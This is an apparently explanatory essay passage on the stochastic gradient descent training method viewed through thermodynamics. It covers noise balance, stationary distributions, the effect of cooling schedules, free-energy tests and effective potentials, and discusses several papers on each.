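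*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) compares uniform noise, which resembles thermal noise, with SGD noise in a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Uniform noise makes the imbalance a² − b² wander ever further from its initial value, while SGD noise, as long as some remains, shrinks it towards zero. SGD therefore settles in this network because its noise differs from thermal noise. The same shrinking effect underlies the noise clock of Das and colleagues.

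The same paper solves for the exact stationary distribution of SGD in this network, treating the steps as very small. If the inputs x come from a standard bell curve and the targets are x plus independent noise of variance 1, training succeeds only when

η/B < 1/3

Near zero, the slope and the noise are both proportional to the weights, so each step multiplies the weights by a random factor. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original value. Random factors therefore shrink the weights on average, and above the threshold this shrinkage outweighs the growth from the slope. The weights then collapse to zero and stay there, so more noise eventually reduces variation, whereas a higher temperature would increase it. With one example per batch, the threshold is a step size of 1/3, which is too large for the small-step approximation to be exact.

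This network also has more than one stationary state. If a and b both start at zero, the slope and the noise are zero and SGD never moves them. If the network has several pairs of weights and none collapses, the ratio between the products of any two pairs keeps its initial value, so the stationary state still depends partly on the initial weights. That ratio doesn't affect the network's output, which depends only on the sum of the products.

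### Runs that end before they settle

Most training recipes reduce the step size towards the end, which lowers the temperature. Huang and Deng compare this to a liquid freezing into a glass, with its atoms stuck in a disordered arrangement.

Suppose one of the two valleys is deeper than the other by 0.01 and has the same shape. At a temperature of 0.05, the Gibbs distribution puts about 55% of runs in the deeper valley. At 0.001, it puts more than 99.99% there. But if the temperature falls from 0.05 too quickly for runs to cross between the valleys, the proportion stays at about 55%. The final temperature is then not enough to predict the final result, which also depends on the cooling schedule and on the noise around the time of freezing, even if the initial weights no longer affect it.

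Even with a constant step size, a network can take much longer to settle than people normally train it. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, about 4,100 passes through the data, and the runs with the smallest step sizes still hadn't settled. Developers often train language models on most of their text only once, and usually stop while the loss is still falling.

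### Where the equilibrium methods work

The equilibrium approach works best close to a single minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* makes four assumptions about this region: the noise follows a bell curve, its strength is roughly constant, the steps are small, and the loss is shaped like a bowl. For one weight in a bowl of curvature h, the predicted variance is

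ηc/(2Bh)

so doubling the batch size halves it. The predicted spread closely matched the measured one for a linear regression on wine-quality data. The small-step assumption can be checked directly for one weight, where the exact variance is larger than the prediction by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh). The prediction is about 5% too low when ηh is 0.1, and only half the true value when ηh is 1.

The method uses the same equation for many weights as in the two-weight example above, so it doesn't need detailed balance and remains accurate when a current flows. But it needs curvature in every direction, so it doesn't apply when some directions are flat.

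Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues tested a thermodynamic account away from the simple bowl. In physics, a system at a fixed temperature and volume minimises its free energy

F = U − TS

where U is the average energy and S is the entropy, which measures how widely the states spread out. They used the average training loss for U and estimated S from the distances between weights along a run. They then asked whether each step size had a temperature at which its own U and S gave a lower F than those of the other step sizes, and whether that temperature rose with the step size.

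The thermal picture held over a broad range of step sizes for a network too small to fit all its training data. A larger network behaved similarly at moderate step sizes, but at small ones its temperature fell towards zero during training. It could fit every example, so its noise faded as it approached a solution. For networks like this, the thermal picture fails at small step sizes, where a trace of the initial weights is most likely to survive.

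However, the test can't establish equilibrium. If we multiply the noise in the two-weight example by s, the average loss becomes s and the entropy becomes log s plus a constant. The free energy s − T log s is lowest at s = T, so the example passes the test with a well-defined temperature even though a current still flows. The experiment supports a regular relation between loss, spread and step size, which is useful for choosing a step size but is little evidence of detailed balance.

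Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, extend the approach to networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, as normalisation layers can ensure. Noise pushes the weights at right angles to their current direction, which lengthens the vector, while weight decay shortens it. With d weights, weight decay λ and noise variance σ² per weight (measured when the vector has length 1), the length settles at

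r = (ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ))^(1/4)

Multiplying the weight decay by 16 therefore halves the length. If weight decay is treated as pressure and r²/2 as volume, the formula becomes the ideal gas law. Sadrtdinov and colleagues derive the formula for noise that is uniform across directions, but the length depends only on the total noise, not on how it is divided among directions. This may help explain why thermodynamic predictions can work in real networks, where the noise is uneven. The paper reports that the predicted effect of step size and weight decay on entropy also closely matched experiments.

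*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) models the loss as a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The weights quickly reach a stationary spread across the valley while still moving slowly along its floor. Under uniform noise, each steep direction adds T/2 to the average loss, whatever its curvature, where T is an effective temperature that falls with the step size. Lowering the step size late in training therefore reduces the loss quickly, even if the weights barely move along the floor. Equilibrium physics can thus accurately describe the spread across the valley while the position along the floor still depends on the initial weights.

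Another approach replaces the loss with an effective potential, which accounts for the noise or the step size. Chaudhari and Soatto define theirs by taking the logarithm of the stationary distribution. Any smooth distribution that is positive everywhere has such a potential, so we can't predict anything from writing the distribution in exponential form until we can calculate the potential without already knowing the distribution.

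Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, use a potential that can be calculated in advance. For gradient descent on the full dataset, it is

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

With the loss θ²/2 and a step size of 0.1, one step takes the weight from 1 to 0.9. In the same time, gradient flow would take it to 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss. The extra term in the modified loss also measures how far training is from being reversible. Even without noise, a step forward from 1 followed by a step backward from 0.9 ends at 0.99 instead of returning to 1.

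Ziyin and colleagues warn against treating the step size as a temperature, because it controls both how strongly the gradient moves the weights and how large the noise is. They trained a two-layer Transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens corrupted, and changed the step size after 1,000 steps. With a larger step size, the updates fluctuated less in the Transformer but more in a simple linear model. They attribute the Transformer's result to its many flat directions, which let it move to solutions where the updates fluctuate less. Larger steps may also have taken the Transformer further through training, which could reduce the fluctuations by itself.

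SGD noise does not always lead to flatter solutions, although the thermal picture might suggest that it does. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model whose perfect solutions range from flat to arbitrarily sharp. When SGD minimises its fluctuations, it selects solutions with one particular sharpness. These can be flatter or sharper than the solutions gradient descent finds without noise, depending on how unevenly the label noise is spread across the network's outputs.
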